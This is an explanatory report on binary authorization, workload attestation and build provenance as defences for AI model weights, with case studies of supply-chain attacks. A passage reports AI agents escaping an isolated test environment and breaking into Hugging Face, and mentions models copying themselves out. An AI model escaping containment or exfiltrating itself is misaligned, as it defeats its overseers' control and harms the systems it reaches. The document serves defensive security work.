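# Binary authorization and workload attestation for code that can read AI model weights

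## What the control is and what it is meant to prevent

Binary authorization is a software-enforced rule that a program may start on a computer only if its source code, build and signature meet a stated policy. Workload attestation establishes which program is requesting an identity or a decryption key before a system grants the request. Google developed its version of these controls to protect its users' data. AI developers have adopted these controls to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model.

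Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner and without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (fragments of words) from a finished model costs less than half a cent.

Suppose an intruder uses a researcher's stolen credentials to reach a weight-holding machine, meaning any computer that holds decrypted weights or can request them. The intruder uploads a program that reads the weights and sends them out in pieces, then tries to start it. Ordinary access control would allow this, since the login is genuine and the researcher is allowed to use the machine. Binary authorization checks the program instead of the person. The machine computes a fingerprint of the uploaded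 file, finds no matching approval, and refuses to start it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the company's internal system and was last updated in May 2024, says that even staff with every necessary permission face this check. It also counts an outsider using an employee's stolen credentials as a form of insider risk.

Workload attestation matters if the copying program starts anyway, perhaps through a software flaw or on a machine with laxer rules. If the developer stores the weights encrypted, the intruder can still copy the file but can't use it without a key. The service that holds the key requires evidence of which program is requesting it, and the copying program has none that satisfies the policy. In Google's system, both checks happen at the same time. The central controller checks the policy before it issues the certificate that a program uses to identify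 itself to other services, so a rejected program neither runs nor gets an identity.

### Hashes, signatures, containers and schedulers

The fingerprint in that example is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file of any length. Under SHA-256, a common formula, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and a capital H changes the beginning to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very good evidence that two files are identical. An allowlist, the list of the only programs a machine may run, can simply be a list of hashes. The drawback is that every new version of every program needs a new entry.

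Digital signatures ease that burden. The signer holds a private key, also called the signing key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a file's hash, and anyone with the public key can verify it. A machine then needs only the public key, and it can accept programs written after it was set up. A valid signature shows only that someone with the signing key approved that exact file, not that they read the code or obtained the key legitimately.

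Large companies usually pack a program into a container with the libraries and settings it needs. A cluster scheduler, the software that assigns work to a pool of machines, decides where the container runs. Google reports that its scheduler, Borg, runs hundreds of thousands of jobs across clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Google treats containers as immutable, so an engineer who wants to change one must rebuild and redeploy the whole package. Every change therefore passes through one place where it can be checked. Each job also runs under a service identity, a cryptographic credential that belongs to the program rather than to the engineer who launched it. An intruder who gets onto a machine directly can bypass the scheduler, so the machine also needs its own check.

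All of this works best for compiled code. A compiler translates the programmer's text into machine instructions in advance and writes them to a file, the "binary" in binary authorization. The file's hash identifies the instructions in it. With Python, the file that the machine starts is an interpreter, a program that reads text at run time and carries out the instructions in it. The interpreter's hash is the same whether it runs a script that sorts a list or one that copies the weights.

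### Two meanings of "attestation"

Software supply chain engineers use "attestation" to mean a signed statement about how a piece of software was built, though "build provenance" is a clearer name for it. Google's build system, for example, signs a certificate for each build, listing the sources, the dependencies, the full build settings and the hashes of the output files.

Hardware engineers use "attestation" to mean remote attestation, which lets a distant party check what software a machine has booted. A chip in the machine holds a private key that ordinary software cannot read. As the machine starts, the system records a hash of each piece of software, called a measurement, before that piece runs. The chip signs the collected measurements on request, and the distant party verifies the signature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft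 from a non-profit task force of security engineers, calls for the same capability in AI accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. It asks for an identity fixed in the accelerator's hardware and secure storage for its keys, so that the chip can attest to its own state even when an attacker has compromised the computer around it.

Build provenance describes a file at the time it was created, but it does not show that a particular machine is running that file. Remote attestation reports the hash of what a machine has loaded, which is informative only if the hash can be traced to source code. The two kinds of evidence can be linked because the same hash can appear in both the build certificate and the hardware's report. Workload attestation may use either or both. The check that Google describes for Borg jobs relies on provenance and policy, but a key service also needs hardware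 evidence if there is reason to doubt the machine itself.

### Whom the control has to stop

How many of these controls a developer needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attacking operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the scale and keeps the existing security levels for weights.

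| Category | Comparable effort | Time and maximum budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with existing tools | Several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months, $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
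| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state backing | A year, $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Under RAND's definition, a system at security level 4 (SL4) "can likely thwart" most of the routine operations in category OC4. RAND estimates that the top nations can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. The definition of level 5 is noticeably weaker, saying that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5). RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought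 no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The intruder with the researcher's password could belong to any category from OC3 to OC5. If its copying program is blocked, a criminal group may have no alternative. A state agency probably has one, because RAND assumes that attackers at that level have many zero-days (software flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered or fixed), and some of those flaws may be in the software that enforces the allowlist. For this reason, RAND's level 4 benchmark, the first to include strict allowlisting, calls for four independent layers of security, and binary authorization can supply one of them.

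Outside estimates of where the leading developers stand on this scale are partly guesswork. A 2026 newsletter essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly level 3, good enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. This rating is the author's judgement, not an audit result. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would allow direct access to the most sensitive weights only within isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run.

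### Running unauthorized code as a kind of attack

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights and groups them into nine categories, including compromising credentials, physical intrusion and recruiting employees. Another category, "Running Unauthorized Code", covers any case in which a device carries out an attacker's commands instead of its owner's. Its four entries all concern software flaws, from old ones the victim never patched to a standing supply of zero-days.

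RAND acknowledges that it drew the categories mainly for readability and that this one overlaps considerably with the rest, since attackers may run code to steal credentials or use stolen credentials to run code. One of its examples is the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. An allowlist on the company's most sensitive servers would not have affected that first step.

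A better reason for keeping the category separate is that attacks from different categories can each form a complete route to the weights, so heavy spending against one leaves the others open. RAND gives the example of a developer with excellent security whose weights are stolen from a forgotten extra copy on a less secure system. For binary authorization, coverage therefore matters as much as strictness, because a single machine that holds weights outside the policy can undo the work done on all the others.

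The category is also wider than its name, because RAND includes methods that might bring no new code into the system. In "living off the land", an attacker uses tools already on the machine. RAND's specific example, return-oriented programming, strings together fragments of legitimate code already in memory to do something the code was not written to do. A check that compares a file's hash with a list when the file starts would not detect this, because every file involved is genuine. Binary authorization therefore covers only the part of the category that involves new programs, and other defences are needed against the misuse of approved ones.

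### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. However, RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The distinction between theft and leaks matters for this control because someone who is already allowed to download the weights doesn't need an unauthorized program to pass them on.

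News searches up to early December 2026 found no confirmed theft since that statement, though some of the year's incidents were related. In April an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was then on limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at the company. Reaching a model is different from copying it, because someone who can only send prompts and read replies can use the model only while that access lasts.

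Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, also doesn't require taking the weights. In September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Binary authorization doesn't prevent distillation done entirely through a model's ordinary interface, because no outside program has to run on the developer's machines.

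An intruder may be an AI model rather than a person, as happened in July at Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to Lawfare, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its own models during an internal test of their hacking ability. The researchers had switched off the usual safety filters and confined the agents to an isolated environment, but they escaped. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing it as an "unprecedented cyber incident". Thiergart and colleagues already count models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, although their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at them. In principle, a check on programs works the same way whether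 a person or a model is logged in.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

### The chain from source to weights

An engineer changes a program and a second engineer reviews the change. An isolated build system compiles the reviewed source into a binary and records build provenance, which ties the binary's hash to that source. A signature made with a signing key then marks the binary as approved. The machine that holds the weights measures its firmware and operating system as they start, and the operating system then refuses to run programs that lack approval. When someone submits a job, the scheduler checks its provenance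 and configuration against the policy and, if they pass, starts the job under a service identity. The job then requests the key that decrypts the weights. A key service checks the job's identity and the machine's signed measurements, and sends the key if both pass, which is called key release. The job can then decrypt the weights and load them onto the accelerators. Each check relies on the ones before it, so if the reviewer misses a harmful change, the build system will record it accurately, the signature will be valid, and the key service will release the key to the job that runs it.

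## How Google's Binary Authorization for Borg decides what may run

Binary Authorization for Borg acts late in that chain, when someone submits a job, and relies on evidence from the earlier steps. Google announced the system in 2019 and described it as a move from "job identity" to "code identity". Under job identity, letting a mail service read a database also meant trusting every employee who could run programs as the mail service. Under code identity, the database's owner trusts a specific piece of reviewed code, which nobody can change without approval. The check now applies to every service on Borg. Borg starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

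### From a code change to a running job

Google keeps most of its source code in one central repository, and at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change before it enters. When Google imports a new version of an open-source library, it checks that the version is appropriate, but it often doesn't review each of the library developers' changes in the same way. A program that passes every later check can therefore contain code that no Google engineer has read.

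An isolated build system compiles the program and signs its build provenance, and the program goes into a container. To run it, someone writes a job configuration that names the container and sets the program's flags, which are options it receives at startup, such as where to write its output. Only the employees responsible for a service, usually its site reliability engineers, can submit jobs under that service's identity.

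The submission goes to the central controller, Borg Prime, which runs the policy check. If the job passes, Borg Prime issues its certificate and starts it. Other services then grant or refuse the job's requests based on its identity's permissions, so a program that started without a certificate couldn't read anything that requires one.

*Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and other Google engineers, divides this kind of check into three steps. The software first verifies the signature on the provenance record. It then compares the file's hash with the hash in the record, since otherwise an attacker could present a harmful file with the genuine record of a harmless one. Finally, it checks the record's contents against the policy.

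Provenance lets a company use one signing key and still restrict each service to code from that service's own repository, because the provenance record names the repository and each service's policy lists the one it accepts. A plain signature check would be simpler, but enforcing the same restriction would require a separate key for every repository, and the build system would have to choose the right key each time, which is hard to audit.

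The check also has to be fast. Google set a target of 100 milliseconds, and an early version missed it by several orders of magnitude because of empty files. The policy engine looked up provenance in a database by file hash. All empty files have the same hash, and many unrelated builds had produced them, so the database held millions of records for that hash. An engineer whose job failed might learn only that "None of these 497,129 records met the policy". Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance along with the file.

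### One policy for each service identity

Google attaches the policy to the service identity, so Borg may refuse a program under one identity and run the same program under another. For example, an engineer might have an unfinished version of a tool that loads a model and measures its accuracy. The policy might let the engineer run it under a development identity that can reach only public test models, but Borg would refuse to run the same file under an identity that can read the company's most valuable weights. Google makes the decision at deployment because it's hard to write a full policy for a program before knowing where it will run and which data it will read.

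This arrangement depends on the data permissions being set correctly. If somebody gives the development identity access to the real weights, code that meets only that identity's loose policy can read them. Google therefore requires Binary Authorization for any identity with access to user data or other sensitive information. The owner of a data service can also configure it to accept requests only from jobs that meet particular requirements.

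By default, a policy requires auditable code, submitted code and submitted configuration. Code is auditable if Google can trace the container back to readable source. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never submitted it to the repository. This requirement helps investigators afterwards but prevents very little. Submitted code must come from a specified place in the repository, which generally implies that someone reviewed it. Submitted configuration means that flags and other start-up parameters go through the same review as code.

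Flags get this treatment because they can change what a reviewed program does. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an option that sets which internal system a public-facing server uses. Pointing it at a test system would cause a major security problem without any change to the code. Compiler options can also change a program's behaviour completely. For example, one option in GCC, a widely used compiler, lets whoever starts a build redefine names in the source. According to the chapter, engineers who know not to release a program from a private copy of the code might still deploy an unreviewed configuration change without hesitation.

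The policy is itself a file that engineers can change only through review. This prevents an insider whose job fails the policy check from loosening the policy alone and submitting the job again. Changes to the job and to the policy both need a second person's approval, but two colluding insiders can still approve each other's changes, and an attacker who controls two accounts can use one to approve changes made by the other.

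### Blocking, daily checks and exceptions

In its main enforcement mode, Borg stops any job from starting if the job violates its policy. Google also checks jobs that have already started against their current policies at least once a day, because owners may tighten a policy while a job is running. This check covers every job, including those that started under an exception.

When the daily process finds a violation, it notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with it. A violating job could run for most of a day before anyone hears about it, and longer before anyone stops it. The process also depends on good logs. On Borg, Spradlin and colleagues had to combine three log sources to reconstruct what a job contained when it started. The daily process also doesn't catch harmful code that a reviewer approved.

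Some services run with less protection. A service with an adequate justification can opt out of blocking, which leaves only the daily check. A service without sensitive data, or one with an approved exception, can have a policy that requires only auditable code or turns Binary Authorization off. Google calls the approved exceptions rare but gives no number. It uses other controls for some machine-learning development, where review before deployment doesn't fit the work well.

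According to Lees and Chuvakin, Google first used a dry-run mode, which logs violations but lets the job start, and found that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically enforce the policy almost from the start. Google doesn't always run the check at deployment. For the Chrome browser, which runs on users' own computers, outside Borg's control, it checks the policy before signing the finished software (Mukherjee, 2021, *The Chromium Chronicle #23*).

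In an outage, waiting for a review may do more harm than skipping it. The emergency bypass lets a developer start a job that the policy would block, and it also keeps Google working if the checking system fails. The developer must give a justification, which the system logs with the job's details and a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the identity. Google mentions no requirement for a second person to approve the bypass first. Spradlin and colleagues warn that attackers may exploit such a mechanism, so they say every use must raise an alarm and lead to a quick audit. They also want bypasses to be rare, because a malicious one is hard to spot among many legitimate ones.

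These rules constrain the people who submit jobs, but someone who controlled Borg Prime or the policy service could presumably approve anything. Google says little about that risk beyond stating that it protects these systems with "strict automated requirements and additional manual controls". The checks on jobs also do not cover the operating system or the scheduler's own programs, which are deployed separately and need their own policy enforcement. Before scheduling any jobs on a machine, Google uses a hardware root of trust, a trusted component built into the machine, to help ensure that only authorized code is running on it.

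### A weight-reading job with one changed flag

Suppose an AI developer runs a system like Google's. One of its approved jobs converts a model's weights to a more compact format and saves the result to a storage location set by a flag. An intruder with a site reliability engineer's credentials submits this job with the flag set to a location the intruder can read. The program is genuine and contains no harmful code.

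The stolen credentials carry the right to submit jobs under this identity. The container traces back to its source, and the source came from the correct place in the repository. The job fails on the requirement for submitted configuration, because the storage location doesn't match the reviewed version. Borg Prime issues no certificate and doesn't start the job. The intruder could try something else:

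| Next attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the same job under a development identity | It may start, but that identity can't read the weights |
| Submit the new location as a configuration change | A second engineer has to approve it |
| Loosen the service's policy | A second engineer has to approve that too |
| Use the emergency bypass | The job starts, and the system notifies two teams |

Only the bypass lets the intruder reach the weights without help. The job presumably receives its usual certificate, since a restored service would be little use without its data. Copying a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. To prevent the theft, someone would have to see the notification, doubt the justification and stop the job within that time. A developer could instead require a second person to approve any bypass for an identity that can read weights,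 though this would slow repairs during an outage.

The refusal also depends on the storage location being set by a flag. If the program instead looked up the location in a database after starting, someone could change the database entry and the job's configuration would still match the reviewed version. Spradlin and colleagues concede that companies can't treat all configuration as code.

### The same kind of check in Kubernetes

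Companies without Borg often use Kubernetes, an open-source scheduler that starts containers in small groups called Pods. A request to start a Pod goes to the cluster's API server, where an admission controller can inspect it and reject it. This check is equivalent to the one at Borg Prime, and it works only if the other machines in the cluster don't accept jobs from anywhere else. Each container starts from a stored package called an image. Kubernetes doesn't check by default who signed an image or how it was built, so companies have to add those checks themselves.

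Google also sells a product called Binary Authorization to customers of its hosted Kubernetes service. According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, a customer's policy can require a signature over an image's hash, with different rules for different clusters, namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) or service accounts. The rule can therefore depend on the job's identity, as on Borg. However, the signed record that Google Cloud describes contains the image's address and hash. The flags are in the Pod's specification, which the signature doesn't cover, so the weight-conversion job with the changed location would pass this check. To stop it, the customer would need a separate rule that inspects the specification.

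*Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a system that Block, a financial technology company, built for itself. The system verifies an image's signature and can also check signed details of the build, such as the source repository, branch and build system. In Block's tests, it rejects an image with a trusted signature if the signed details list the wrong build system. Block inspects the Pod because that is what finally runs, whichever higher-level object created it. The same admission controller enforces security rules on Pod configuration. These rules could forbid a particular storage location, but that is weaker than requiring that a second engineer has reviewed the exact configuration.

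When the checking service is down, Google's product lets the image start and records the event, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*. Spradlin and colleagues think this is often necessary to keep services available, especially when a company first introduces the check. Block's system instead rejects an ordinary Pod if the check doesn't finish within 10 seconds, though it lets Pods in system namespaces through. To stay within that limit, it stores results for up to an hour, so an approval may remain in effect after the company stops trusting the key behind it. Rejecting is safer for a machine that holds weights, because otherwise an attacker who can disable the checking service could run an unapproved image.

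Google's product also exempts some system images by default because a cluster needs them to start. Customers can exempt other images by address, which makes permission to store images at those addresses about as sensitive as permission to edit the policy. In an emergency, a user can request a bypass in the Pod's specification. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes an automatic log entry for each use, but customers are responsible for auditing the entries or attaching an alert to them.

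Enforcement happens only when the image is deployed, so Pods that are already running keep running even if a customer tightens the policy. An additional feature checks running Pods at least every 24 hours and logs violations, but Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* states that this feature does not terminate Pods.

A Kubernetes administrator may be able to remove the check. Admission policies are ordinarily objects in the cluster, and a sufficiently privileged user can delete them (Kubernetes, 2026). A new cluster also accepts requests for a while before anyone has created its policies, and this gap can be significant when a company restores a cluster from a backup. As a remedy, version 1.36 includes an early test feature that makes the API server load policies from files on its own disk before it accepts any requests. Nobody can delete those policies through the API. Anyone who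 can write to that disk can still change them, though fewer people should have that access. A cluster with several API servers needs the same files on each, because Kubernetes doesn't synchronize them.

### Programs that start inside an approved container

An admission check examines an image before a container starts from it. Once the container is running, a process inside it can download or create another program and start it without sending a request to the API server. Borg's check has the same limit because it also happens before the job runs. The new program may also be able to use the approved job's certificate. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a weight-serving program could then read whatever that program is allowed to read, and every record of the image and its configuration would still be accurate.

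Controlling everything that executes in the container would mean checking each program as it starts. Some security products do part of this by looking for "drift", meaning executables that weren't in the original image. Microsoft's *Binary drift detection and blocking* describes a tool that can raise an alert or block the program, although blocking is still in preview and the default rule ignores drift. Google Cloud's *Added Binary Executed* describes a similar alert that arrives after the program has run. Google Cloud rates it as low severity because a customer might not keep its containers unchanged. A developer that does keep them unchanged on machines that hold model weights should treat the alert as a probable intrusion.

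A tool that blocks every new executable can still miss new code that an existing program runs. According to Sysdig's *Container Drift Policy*, the company's tool doesn't detect a downloaded Python script if the Python interpreter was already in the image.

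## How a trusted build pipeline links a program to reviewed source

Borg's policy check reads a provenance record written by the system that built the program. An attacker who controls that build system can get a harmful program past the check without touching Borg. This kind of attack happened in October 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that companies use to send requests to many different AI models. According to LiteLLM, its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, so the malicious version carried a genuine signature.

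### One build, step by step

Suppose an AI developer builds the program that loads a model's weights and answers users' requests. The build starts from one exact version of the source, called a commit, which has its own hash. The source includes a file that lists the outside packages the program needs, called dependencies, with a version and hash for each, a practice known as pinning. The build system downloads the packages, computes their hashes and stops if any hash doesn't match the list. This check catches a package whose file somebody has replaced while keeping the same name and version.

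The system then starts a fresh worker, usually a virtual machine or container, that exists only for this build. Isolation is necessary because a build can run almost any code, including scripts that come with the dependencies. If the worker has no network access, those scripts can't send secrets out or download unlisted files. Destroying the worker afterwards removes anything they left behind. Google keeps its build system separate from the employees who start builds and designed it so that one build can't influence another.

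When the compiler finishes, a control service outside the worker hashes the output, then writes and signs the provenance record. The build steps must not have access to the signing key, because a malicious dependency could otherwise sign a record that links any file to any source.

### The fields of a provenance record

A common format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an open specification that includes key ideas from Google's Borg system. Under the format that SLSA defines, the record for the weight-serving program might look like this:

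| Field | Example | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The program's SHA-256 hash | Compares it with the file that is about to run |
| builder.id | The developer's build service | Checks that it trusts this service and that the right key signed for it |
| buildType | "Compile from a Git repository" | Uses it to interpret the parameters |
| externalParameters | The repository and branch | Compares them with the expected values, since whoever starts the build can choose them |
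| internalParameters | The worker's settings | Usually nothing, because the trusted service set them |
| resolvedDependencies | The exact commit and the hash of each package | Can compare them with a list of approved versions |
| metadata | Build number, start and finish times | Nothing, but investigators can use it to find the logs |

At SLSA's highest build level, the record of external parameters must be complete, so that nobody outside the build service can influence a build without the record showing it. SLSA recommends keeping compiler options in files next to the source, which means a verifier who checks the commit also checks the options.

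The list of dependencies is less reliable because its completeness is only "best effort", even at the highest level. A program may therefore contain a package that its record omits. Build caches, which keep files from earlier builds to save time, are usually missing from the record too, because the specification treats them as part of the build service that the verifier has already decided to trust. Attackers have exploited that trust at least twice.

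### SLSA's levels for builds and source code

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, grades the build and the source separately, so a program can have a well-protected build of code that nobody reviewed (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Build* defines three build levels above zero, and SLSA's *Source* defines four source levels.

| Level | Main requirement | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as releasing from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
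| Build 2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| Build 3 | The service isolates builds and keeps the signing secret away from their steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other users of the service or holders of stolen credentials |
| Source 1 | The code is under version control | Uncertainty about which version went into a build |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history and records how each version arose | Quiet rewriting of the history |
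| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the organization's own rules | Changes that skip those rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to each change | Harmful changes by one insider or one stolen account |

According to the specification, a level 1 record is "trivial to bypass or forge", and a level 2 record may still be easy to forge for someone willing to attack the system. Forging a level 3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". The state agencies in RAND's top categories may be exceptions, and they are the adversaries most likely to want a leading model's weights.

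Someone has to examine the build service, decide which SLSA level it meets, and trust its public key up to that level, because a verifier can't work out the level from the program itself. Under SLSA, a program's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a program with a level 3 build may contain packages with no provenance.

### Signing each step with in-toto

A build record covers a single step, but in-toto, the open framework behind SLSA's record format, can cover the whole route from source to release. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the required steps, who may perform each one, and how files should pass between them. The person or machine that performs a step then signs a record of the files' hashes before and after it. At the end, a verifier checks that the right party signed every step and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.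 If someone swaps a file between testing and packaging, the hashes won't match. In a 2023 post on SLSA's blog, in-toto's maintainers noted that some users were surprised to learn that in-toto defines this kind of verification as well as the record format.

The method is weaker against tampering inside a step. A compromised build machine can sign an accurate record of the reviewed source that went in and the harmful binary that came out. Source and binary always have different hashes, so the verifier cannot detect the tampering from the record.

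### Altered builds and altered release files

SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors corporate networks, suffered that kind of attack. According to SLSA's summary, the attacker compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. The implant replaced a source file while the compiler was running and then restored the original, so the repository looked clean. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates in 2020 and estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them.

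Code review would not have caught this attack, because the reviewed code was harmless. Checking SolarWinds' signature would not have caught it either. A provenance record from the same platform would probably have missed it too, since the record would have named the correct commit. Using a fresh worker for every build would have removed an implant on the worker, but not one in the service that creates the workers. To address this problem, SLSA is drafting requirements for the build service to compare a worker's initial state with known good values and run on hardware that can attest to its state. Independently rebuilding Orion from the same source would have shown that the shipped program was different.

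A maintainer added the harmful code in the attack on xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining partial control of the project, then released two versions in early 2024 with a backdoor aimed at remote logins. The release archives contained a build script, missing from the public repository, that extracted hidden code from files that looked like test data. In *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, advises projects not to accept such opaque binary files because people and tools can't easily review them.

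The xz release would have passed a signature check because a legitimate maintainer made it. Building from the repository instead of the release archive would have left out the script, so the hidden code would never have run. Provenance for the archive could also have shown that it didn't match the repository. But a maintainer who knew about these checks could have tried to put the script in the repository as well. Two-person approval would then have been the remaining obstacle, and it isn't a very strong one here because SLSA requires source systems to show reviewers readable changes for plain text but only recommends a readable form for other files.

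### Malicious packages with genuine provenance

In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision, in two rounds. In the first, they poisoned a cache that the project's automated build used, and the build then produced malicious packages and published them with genuine provenance. In the second, they used an old upload token that the project had never revoked. Those packages had no provenance, and nothing had changed in the source repository at the time.

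A rule that accepts only packages with provenance from the official workflow would therefore have blocked the second round and allowed the first. PyPI reports that the provenance records still helped investigators by showing that the first packages had come through the project's own workflow, which narrowed the search to the source and the build. To prevent the first round, Ultralytics would have had to stop its release build from using any cache that less trusted builds could write to. SLSA's third build level requires this kind of separation, even between builds in the same project.

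The same weakness reappeared in TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how an outsider's proposed change, which nobody had accepted, ran in an automated test and left malicious files in a shared cache. Release builds later loaded those files, which took a short-lived upload credential from the build worker's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The normal publishing step never ran, because the malicious code had broken the tests.

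*TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, from the security company CybelAngel, reports that the packages carried valid SLSA provenance and calls this a first for npm, the main JavaScript registry. However, when npm introduced provenance in 2023, SLSA's blog described it as level 2, which covers changes made after the build. This attack happened during the build and relied on one build influencing another, which level 3 forbids. Two-person review of the main branch would not have caught it, because the harmful change never entered that branch. TanStack's suggestions include checking that a release came from the expected step of the workflow, or having a person approve each publication.

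Attackers can use one victim's pipeline to reach another victim. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among those attacked through TanStack. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

### LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in seven months. On 24 March, two malicious versions were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the incident to a compromise of the security scanner Trivy. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines may also have leaked.

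The attacker seems to have uploaded the March versions with stolen credentials, and the team found no malicious code in the main branch. Requiring provenance from the official build would probably have blocked those versions. Pinning also worked. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, one of its own deployment routes used pinned dependencies and did not rely on the bad packages. The team then built a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks.

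In October an attacker used that pipeline rather than bypassing it. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. The team noticed the mistake and removed the file, but never revoked the key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) describes the later steps. The key gave the attacker access to a platform for AI agents, which held an access token for GitHub, the service that hosts LiteLLM's code. The team had given the agents this token so they could propose code changes, but it carried the organization owner's full rights. The attacker used it to run build jobs on temporary branches and steal two engineers' tokens.

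On 21 October the attacker overrode the branch protection and pointed the release pipeline at a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. To publish more often, the team had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

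The release passed the signature check and the two-person rule, although no second person was involved. Requiring an exact match on the repository name would have stopped the release from being accepted, provided the provenance record listed the repository the pipeline actually used. Requiring the physical device might have stopped it earlier, though an attacker with the owner's rights could perhaps have changed that rule too. Review of the main branch didn't prevent the token theft, because jobs on temporary branches could access the tokens without review. Restricting secrets to builds of reviewed code would have blocked that access.

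PyPI quarantined the malicious release after an hour and 45 minutes. Container images that included it stayed available for nearly an hour longer under labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". Anyone who fetched "latest" during that period got the malicious version. Pinning an older image by its hash would have prevented this.

Build automation attracts attackers partly because it holds so many credentials. In November, an attacker used stolen accounts to plant a program that ran in the automated builds of at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). If one account was enough to add the program, requiring a second person's approval would have made the attack harder, unless the attacker also held that person's account.

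### Bringing in outside code

An AI developer can build its own program correctly and still include a harmful package. In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python toolkit for building AI agents. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit. It collected stored passwords and requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud. It was unclear how the attackers got permission to publish, so nobody can yet tell whether a provenance check would have caught the malicious versions.

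In a program that reads model weights, such a package would run under the program's service identity, and the container would have accurate provenance and an approved configuration. Google often doesn't review each outside change itself. It suggests that other companies start by keeping a repository of all the third-party code they use and vetting it regularly.

A company can keep its own copies of approved packages in a private mirror and allow build workers to download only from there. An attacker who replaces a file on the public registry can't affect a version the company has already stored. The mirror also needs to control package names. Many package managers identify a package by name alone, as Kydyraliev pointed out in 2024 on SLSA's blog, so they may fetch a stranger's public package instead of an internal one with the same name. A mirror that automatically copies every new release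 will also copy malicious ones.

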